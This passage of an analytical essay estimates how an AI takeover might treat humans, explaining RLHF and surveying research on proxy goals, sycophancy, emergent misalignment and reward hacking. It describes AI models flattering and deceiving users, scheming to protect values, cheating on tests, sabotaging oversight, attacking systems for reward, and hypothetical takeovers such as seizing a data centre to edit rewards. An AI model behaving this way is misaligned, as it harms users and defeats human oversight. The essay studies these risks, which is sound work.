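Christiano and Soares have argued about this. By kindness, Christiano means caring a little about whether weak creatures get what they want. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies would spend far more on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have similarly messy preferences. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI cares a bit, but thinks 10% is too low.

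In a longer exchange with Soares, he adds that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, are at least slightly kind to animals that can never repay them. Training seems at least as likely as evolution to produce some kindness, since AIs learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and do better in training if they appear kind.

Soares replies that "kindness" covers a huge range of preferences, and that people would not enjoy the results of most of them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples. An AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Another might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth.

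Christiano answers that someone who tries to help a creature, and sees that it hates the plan, will normally try a different plan, and that avoiding murder doesn't require a correct theory of human welfare. Soares worries less that people would object than that they would approve of each small change and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

On the question of extinction, Christiano seems to have the better argument. Leaving people alone is a simple way to be kind, and an AI that could not tell what people wanted could still see that they didn't want to die. But Soares's examples are a serious problem for the claim that people would be fine if an AI were slightly kind. The exchange also moved him somewhat towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred rather than kill them, which is important for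 neural torture. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000, and was unsure where he would end up.

People may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend much more on farming and eating them, so a small amount of kindness can coexist with greater harm. Competition could also eliminate that kindness. If many AIs compete for resources over a long period, those that spend nothing on people should slowly gain on those that spend a little, unless the AIs agree to stop competing.

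### Survival without power

If the AI has a strong enough motive to keep people alive, they might live in shelters while it dismantles the planet around them, keep the Earth but nothing beyond it, or live in something like a zoo. All of these count as human irrelevance if the AI doesn't tamper with people's brains.

How humans treat other species gives some support to the view that people would survive without power. People keep bees because pollination is useful, avoid jellyfish because swimming elsewhere is easier than exterminating them, and ignore plankton. More power makes extermination easier, but it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier, so an AI's power alone isn't a reason to expect it to kill.

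These comparisons show that indifference need not be fatal, but they do not help much in estimating how often it would be. Humans can ignore plankton because plankton rarely occupy anything humans want. Rainforest animals do occupy things humans want, and human indifference has destroyed many of them. An AI that began its expansion on Earth would probably treat people more like rainforest animals than like plankton. Cooperation also seems unlikely to last once an AI has effectively all the power, for the reasons given earlier that people would probably be poor colleagues for a superintelligence.

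Cooperation is more promising before a takeover. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI with a dependable income has less to gain from risking a takeover attempt, so these measures would mostly reduce the chance of one. They would do less to preserve human influence, since AIs that earned most of the world's income would presumably also have most of the influence.

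Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could become irrelevant even without any AI trying to seize power. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have to hire people and make things that people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to. If AIs can do nearly all of this work, firms that keep humans in charge will lose out to firms that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens.

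People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by passing laws that preserve human jobs. But companies that had grown rich from AI would have the money and the motive to change those laws and the culture that supported them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy, and most economic activity eventually has nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence. They think the process could plausibly end in extinction.

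The argument depends on AI improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios and identifies this as an assumption they share. The assumption could be wrong if, for example, mass unemployment caused enough political or economic disruption to stop companies from building better AI. That might only postpone the problem, but a long enough delay would give people time to respond.

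In gradual disempowerment no AI seizes power, so it doesn't affect how likely each outcome is once a takeover has happened. But it does add to the overall chance that people end up powerless. A comparison of overall probabilities should therefore treat irrelevance as more likely, relative to neural torture, than a comparison limited to takeovers would.

### What survival implies for neural torture

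Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction is the wrong probability to use for step K in the chain, which requires the AI to keep living people. His figure is an average over every AI that might take over, most of which may have no goal about human states, whereas K supposes that the AI has one. His definition of death also includes drastic changes made without consent, so his 75% consists mostly of worlds in which at least some people survive fairly intact.

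The motives that would produce those worlds mostly give the AI no reason to alter anyone's brain. An AI that respects what people want would leave their brains alone, because most people would object. One that keeps people to sell them would want to avoid damaging them, and a buyer who cared about humans would presumably prefer them unharmed. An AI that spares people because killing them isn't worth the effort would be unlikely to operate on eight billion brains. Life under such an AI might still be miserable, as it is for many farmed cattle, but the misery would come from neglect or poor conditions.

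The exceptions are AIs that keep people alive because they value a particular human feature. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found humans the most fascinating thing possible, and that being valued as historical relics would be horrible too. It adds that an AI that picked up preferences from its surroundings, with no bias towards what people like, would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. These are the kinds of survival that could lead to neural torture, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect any of them to happen.

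A higher chance of survival therefore doesn't always mean a higher chance of neural torture. If we learned that aliens would pay well for unharmed humans, irrelevance would become more likely, mostly because extinction would become less likely. Neural torture would, if anything, become less likely too. But if we learned that AIs tend to develop strong preferences about what people feel or say, survival and neural torture could both become more likely.

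## How training on human approval could produce goals about people

Companies train chatbots by rewarding answers people like, so a model could plausibly end up caring about what people think or feel. If it did, step R in the chain would succeed. How often this happens depends on how the reward reaches the model and how closely the model's eventual goals resemble whatever earned it reward.

### How RLHF works

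The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

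*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first step and ranked the model's answers for the second. The second step used about 33,000 prompts. The third used about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers instead of people. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

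Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a business plan. Answer A is warm and encouraging, answer B is blunt, and the rater prefers A. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out, the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring A depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

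Developers fit the reward model by making this loss as small as possible over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would push A's score up and B's down. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score doesn't measure how pleased anybody is.

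In the third step, training raises the language model's average score minus a penalty:

average r − β × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.5. Three possible results compare as follows:

| Chance of giving answer A | Average score | Penalty | Total |
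|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The best policy gives the encouraging answer 88% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty therefore keeps the model fairly close to what it had already learned, mostly from human writing, while a weaker penalty lets the reward model's scores largely determine its answers.

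People's preferences shaped the scores, but the language model receives only a number in the third step. Ouyang and colleagues also stress that the preferences came from a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and that the method does not fit a model to any broader notion of "human values".

### What a model trained this way might want

Training largely determines how a model behaves on its training tasks, but it leaves open which goals the model has. Having a goal here means only that the model tends to choose actions it expects to bring about a particular outcome. A model that usually gives the encouraging answer might be trying to help the user, please the rater or get a high score, or it might simply favour encouragement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that try to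 satisfy their grader, the process that scores their outputs. Such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

There are at least five candidates for the goal:

| What the model might want | Does it concern people? |
|---|---|
| What the raters wanted, such as useful and honest help | Yes |
| The raters' approval | Yes |
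| The reward signal itself | Usually not |
| A trait that went along with high ratings | Sometimes |
| Something unrelated | Rarely |

Developers hope that training will produce an AI that shares the raters' aims. An AI that fully shared them would presumably not take over against the raters' wishes, so the relevant case after a takeover is an AI with a partial or distorted version of those aims, such as an urge to help people whether or not they want help.

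Seeking reward is not always the same as seeking approval. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three goals that an AI trying to maximise reward might have. It might care about the number stored in a company's data centre, and could seize the building and edit the record. It might care that certain people enter a high number, and could take them hostage. Or it might care that people believe it is doing a good job, and could control everything they see or change their beliefs directly through drugs or brain surgery. Only the third goal is about what happens in people's minds, and an AI with the first would have no use for people once it held the data centre.

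Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classifies the possible goals differently. An AI might want a high reward for the current episode (all the actions that share a reward) or the highest return on a single action. Or it might want to influence how the deployed AI behaves, even if this means giving up some reward. None of these goals is about people. The third depends on people while developers decide what to deploy, but a takeover would end that dependence.

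Traits that correlate with high ratings are harder to classify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them. For example, a rater who wants accurate answers might favour confident ones with plenty of references. A model could then come to value confidence or references for their own sake, and neither has much to do with people. Another model might come to value being thanked, which is a goal about people.

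Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how far such goals could drift with an invented chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recounts four versions of the story. In the simplest, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a toy example, Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat and express delight. In another, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills all the humans and talks to those instead. In a third, odd strings of text trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, so it arranges to receive them forever. In the last, it prefers angry partners to happy ones. All four goals come from the same training, but the one involving odd strings isn't about people, and the one involving artificial partners would pass step R only on a generous reading.

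The last candidate, an unrelated goal, is mainly a possibility for schemers, whose good behaviour in training would leave their real goals largely untouched.

### Why goals about people seem likely

A language model learns from people's writing and then learns to handle their requests, which is hard to do without detailed concepts of gratitude, annoyance and distress. Sharing these concepts with people doesn't determine a model's goals, but RLHF makes some of them useful. A model that recognises what will annoy a rater, and avoids it, gets more reward from the start of RLHF.

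Cotra made an influential early attempt to work out where this leads. She imagines a company that trains a single powerful model, Alex, using human feedback on many tasks. She assumes that companies race ahead, that this method can produce extremely capable models, and that developers take only basic precautions. Alex would come to understand its raters very well and would learn to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible and disregarding what the trainers intended whenever that scores higher. If the raters believed something false, Alex would get better ratings by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would score higher if it hid any evidence it found for natural selection.

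She is much less sure what Alex would want. She thinks Alex may be more likely to want to help humans than to have a random goal such as making paperclips, because an urge to help would have increased reward early in training, when Alex understood little about its situation. But urges to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly would also have increased reward, and so might low-level drives that people would find incomprehensible. Later on, Alex could play the training game equally well with any of these goals. Her argument is therefore a reason to think goals about people are more likely than if all goals were equally likely, but it doesn't make them the default.

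Developers also try to give models goals about people on purpose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that intended motives could have a head start if developers make them very salient, for example through a written specification of how the model should behave. If the attempt goes slightly wrong, the model may well end up with a distorted concern for people, though Mink's strings of text suggest that a small error in training could instead produce goals quite unrelated to them.

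Observed failures also tend to follow proxies. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for, and a network that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting pneumonia. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports similar failures in current language models, which write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. These behaviours are obviously connected with doing well in training, and none of them looks like a random aim such as making titanium cubes.

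This is good evidence against treating all goals alike, but much weaker evidence for goals about people, because a direction of travel, a hospital and a software test are not human states. A proxy is likely to be about people only if developers reward something about people.

### Which motives training favours

The behavioral selection model offers a way to compare the candidate motives. In this model, a motive gains influence over an AI to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that only wanted to write correct code would do well, but it would lose points whenever a test contained an error or the reward model gave higher scores for something other than correctness.

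Three kinds of motive could score better than the intended one. An agent could seek reward, or something very close to it. It could be a schemer that seeks reward only to gain power later. Or it could have a combination of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the best score. The behavioral selection model doesn't imply that one of these must displace the intended motive, since developers never train a model to perfection, and current models still behave much as their earlier training on text would suggest. The intended motive could therefore keep much of its influence despite scoring slightly worse.

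The patchwork is the most likely of the three to support step R. A model might want to pass tests while coding and to please the user while chatting. It would then have at least one goal about people, but R would matter after a takeover only if that goal were strong enough to affect how the AI used its power.

Training on varied tasks probably works against such patchworks. A wish for reward helps a model on every task, while a wish for human approval helps only on tasks judged by a person or something that imitates one. *Physics of RL* (2026) formalises the intuition that training on diverse tasks might favour widely applicable motives, provided that what a model learns on one task carries over to others.

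Højmark and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They found that the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. One late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This grader is an automated process, so an AI that cared only about its approval would care about people's feelings only as far as they affected the software.

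### Whether models aim at reward at all

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem mentioned earlier, argues that trained systems do not aim at reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he thinks the conditions under which they would are too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful AIs. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The behavioral selection model borrows his example of a robot that picks up litter. Rewarding the robot strengthens a habit such as "if there is litter in view, grab it". It would strengthen a wish for reward only if that wish had helped produce the action, and a robot with no concept of reward could not have had such a wish.

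The same page reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees, maintaining that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. Unlike the robot, language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doesn't expect reward to become the main goal. The results for o3 suggest that models can at least become very sensitive to what they believe a grader wants, whether or not they value its approval for its own sake.

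Even if Turner is right, his argument is only a weak objection to the idea that training could produce goals about people. It counts mainly against the reward signal becoming the AI's goal, and that is the candidate goal least likely to concern people. If reward strengthens whatever a model was attending to, a model rewarded for consoling upset users should acquire habits, and perhaps motives, that concern upset users. His argument does make it less likely that an AI would pursue a single simple goal everywhere, and a habit of consoling the current user is very different from a plan for all of humanity.

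### What the comparison with evolution suggests

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection by comparing AI training with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) applies the comparison to an AI trained to win approval. Once it had more power, the AI might discover that it could drug people into expressing happiness. Or it might have a strange internal preference best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose, which supplies no energy, is from sugar.

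The comparison with evolution is a strong reason to doubt that a model will want exactly what its trainers rewarded. It would also have been very hard to predict that selection for reproduction would produce people who want Buddhist enlightenment or a theory of quantum gravity, two examples from Astral Codex Ten's review.

But the desires that Cotra lists as products of evolution (sex, companionship, money and prestige) all involve other people, presumably because our ancestors' chances of reproducing depended so heavily on the people around them. By the same reasoning, an AI whose rewards depended heavily on people might have many desires about them, even if its developers intended none of those desires.

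### The shift away from human ratings

Success in training now depends less directly on people than it did when Cotra wrote. Lambert describes three methods that developers use after a model has learned to predict text. They train it on examples of good answers, adjust it to people's preferences through RLHF and related methods, and train it on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the third and newest method, a program might check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, so nobody has to rate the output. RLHF attracted much of the interest in this stage of training in early 2023, but Lambert now calls it "just one piece of post-training". He also describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify.

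Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that the leading companies are still scaling up reinforcement learning massively. If most of that growth is in checkable tasks, such as writing proofs and programs, human ratings make up a shrinking share of a model's reward. A model that gets most of its reward from such tasks is less likely to develop goals about people, because the proxies closest to its reward are things like passing tests.

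Even where there is no right answer to check, the judge may be another AI. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes how rewards for language models first came from measuring how many words a text shared with a reference answer, and then from comparing meanings. Researchers next trained reward models on human preferences, and later introduced feedback from AI. An AI judge has usually learned its standards from people, so human taste still influences the result. But after a takeover, a model that valued the judge's approval could get it by running the judge on a computer.

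This is probably the best argument against R, but an important limit is that companies still have to sell their models to people. The behavioral selection model points out that developers test a model before releasing it, sometimes just by talking to it, and change its training if they dislike the result. Human approval can therefore act as a filter even when it supplies none of the reward. But the filter favours models that seem pleasant and trustworthy, and a capable schemer that wanted to be deployed would try hard to seem that way.

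### How a takeover changes the odds

Step R applies only if a takeover has happened, and AIs with modest goals are less likely to take over, as noted earlier. Many of the goals that training favours may be modest. Redwood Research argues that many reward-seeking AIs would be easy to satisfy, since developers could give them what they want. Such an AI may also care only about its current task, which makes it less likely to cooperate with copies of itself. An AI that wants its current user's approval is presumably easy to satisfy too, because it can often get that approval by being useful.

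The ambitious goals that lead to takeovers might not come directly from training. Redwood Research worries that a single copy of an AI could acquire an ambitious goal while working, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it on to other copies through shared memory. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection could change an AI's motives. An AI that thought for a long time about what it wanted might drop a crude wish for approval or turn it into a much more general goal about what people believe.

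All this makes R less likely than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, but we still shouldn't assume that the AI's goal is random, because even a schemer has to get its goal from somewhere. The behavioral selection model cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which schemed only rarely, to protect animal welfare values in some contexts and harmlessness in others. Both are recognisably human concerns about the welfare of others, which the model had absorbed from its training. Behaviour in a few contexts is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it is enough to make a probability of one in a million for R look indefensible. A probability above one half would also be hard to defend while automated checks and AI judges supply more and more of the reward.

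## What experiments show about the goals of trained models

Nobody can observe the goals of an AI that has taken over, so evidence about step R has to come from much weaker systems. Researchers usually put a trained system in a situation where two possible goals would lead to different behaviour and see what it does. The results show fairly clearly that training can produce unintended goals, but it is harder to tell how often those goals are about people.

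### Proxy goals in game-playing agents

Some of the clearest examples come from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent mentioned earlier that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. The agent had to dodge enemies and obstacles in a game called CoinRun, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, although it picked up the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

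In a second game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys for themselves as well as for opening chests.

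It can be hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so something about the network or the learning method must have biased the agent towards colour.

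Even one agent may have more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The second part's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

These games contain no people, so the experiments can't show whether proxy goals tend to concern people. They show that more varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

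Varied training helps only if some of the situations reward the intended goal and the proxy differently. Chatbots train on an enormous variety of conversations, but no chatbot has had the chance during training to satisfy a user by altering the user's brain. A model that wants to give satisfying help would therefore have earned much the same reward as one that wants people to be in a satisfied state.

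### Models trained on users' ratings

Paying attention to people is much more useful to a model that depends on users' ratings than to a CoinRun agent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied feedback, which the researchers turned into thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

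The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or an opinion on politics. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told others that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Larger models from another company, Google's Gemma 2 family, also became much more harmful.

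Most real people presumably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers ran a version of the emotional support conversations in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This is some of the best evidence that rewarding approval can make a model's behaviour depend on what individual people are like, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a goal about people. The chatbot may have learned which words get a thumbs up from which kind of user, without having any goal beyond the next rating. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much.

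The harm also seems to have been a by-product. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and rarely gave openly harmful motives. We shouldn't take that reasoning at face value, since training on ratings had distorted it towards whatever earned reward. But the experiment didn't reward suffering itself, and the chatbot earned the same reward from a user who enjoyed being encouraged as from one who benefited from good advice.

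A similar problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

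The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

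The episode makes the simulated results more believable, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company noticed the problem and reversed it within days. An AI that sought approval this obviously would probably be stopped before it could take over.

### Flattery in current models

Models continued to flatter users after that update. In March 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study in *Science* that compared 11 models with human advisers. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the study, reports that human advisers told people they were in the right in 39% of cases, and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had decided that the writer was at fault,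 and the models still took the writer's side in 51% of them.

The Stanford researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. Lee reports that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. If users prefer AIs that flatter them, companies have a reason to make their AIs flattering.

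In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann reach a less worrying conclusion. They asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They also point out that the Stanford experiments compared a flattering AI with a deliberately unflattering one, and so can't show how using AI compares with deciding alone.

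For step R, how widespread the behaviour is matters more than its effect on users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. A Russian report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a different Stanford study, which found that flattery was one of only three known weaknesses of language models that had worsened over the years. The studies may have measured different kinds of flattery, so it is unclear whether the problem is growing.

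We can't tell from how much these models flatter people whether they aim for approval or have merely picked up an agreeable way of talking. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to a version instructed to flatter them more, so a model that aimed for approval would flatter people only up to a point.

How easily flattery can be reduced is a little more informative. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found that a simple guardrail cut the average flattery score from 2.21 to 1.16. This makes flattery look more like a habit than a goal a model would protect, although a model that wanted approval might also stop flattering people once it learned they disapproved.

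Most tests of flattery cannot detect a lasting goal. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), for example, tests recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with separate requests and no memory between them. Such a test can show that a model tends to agree with people, but not that it is trying to bring about anything after its reply.

### Hostility after narrow training

Other experiments have produced models that express contempt for people or a wish to control them. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o a little further on code with security flaws. They first reported the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code,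 compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave harmful or violent advice.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The code alone does not seem to cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original work, the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The model had apparently learned something about the intentions of someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

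Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside the model. They also produced it by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features became more active after the harmful training.

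One feature stood out, which Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, while reducing it in the retrained models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that training it to give bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with their other tendencies.

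In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

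These results weaken the premise that few AI goals would involve people. A network trained on human writing has learned how villains talk, and villains' goals usually involve other people. An AI that wanted to dominate humanity would need people to be alive, while one that wanted to make titanium cubes would not.

These results are much weaker evidence that an AI would act like a villain for long. The answers are short texts, mostly replies to questions that invite alarming answers, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Not every misaligned answer shows hostility, either. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent to harm or control people, but also encouragement of anything illegal or unethical. In one of their examples, a model suggests bank robbery to somebody who needs money quickly.

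Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) produced it in all four of the models it tested, whatever text the models had first been trained on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the training data can greatly change the result. The length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct its models almost immediately.

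Model size may explain some of the disagreement, because the two models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* were among the largest tested. If larger models are more susceptible, the low overall rate is not very reassuring about future systems.

The effect often seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in one model with 120 examples of secure code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had acquired a deep hatred of people. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that some remedies only confine the behaviour to particular contexts.

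Direct tests of whether models want people to suffer seem to be rare. The nearest example is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers told Google's Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character and asked it what was meaningful. The model refused and answered that meaning comes from things like empathy, not from inflicting harm. When the researchers also adjusted its internal activity, it praised slow, painful downfalls and called the screams the best part.

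The model could express sadism in detail, but only when the researchers both asked for it and interfered with the network. Almost any model trained on enough fiction should be able to do this. It would be much more worrying if a model repeatedly chose to hurt people when it could have gained something else by not hurting them.

### Cheating and the wish to satisfy a grader

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended, is a more realistic cause of emergent misalignment than training on deliberately bad examples. Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

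Anthropic found broader effects in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, its researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and went on to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. Strict instructions not to cheat made the deception and sabotage more likely. As in Betley's finding about educational code, the effects of the same behaviour seem to depend on whether the model has reason to treat it as wrong.

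In a later and larger experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 tasks they knew were open to cheating. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that the model would do serious harm for a high score. In simulations, it attacked other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, and it gave dangerous advice when it thought a grader wanted that. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

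But the model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond its current task. They also warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed anything wrong with it, so passing such tests is not strong evidence of good goals.

Training a model to cheat can also make it more responsive to its grader in general. Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found that extra training in reward hacking raised the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. OpenAI acknowledges in its article on the method that such a shift doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose.

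These experiments support the indifference argument better than the work on personas does. The model in the Anthropic study was willing to hurt people, but its goal was a score, and people were either obstacles to it or useful for getting it. After a takeover, such a model would resemble Cotra's example of an AI that wants only the number in the data centre, and step R would fail.

### What models choose when given options

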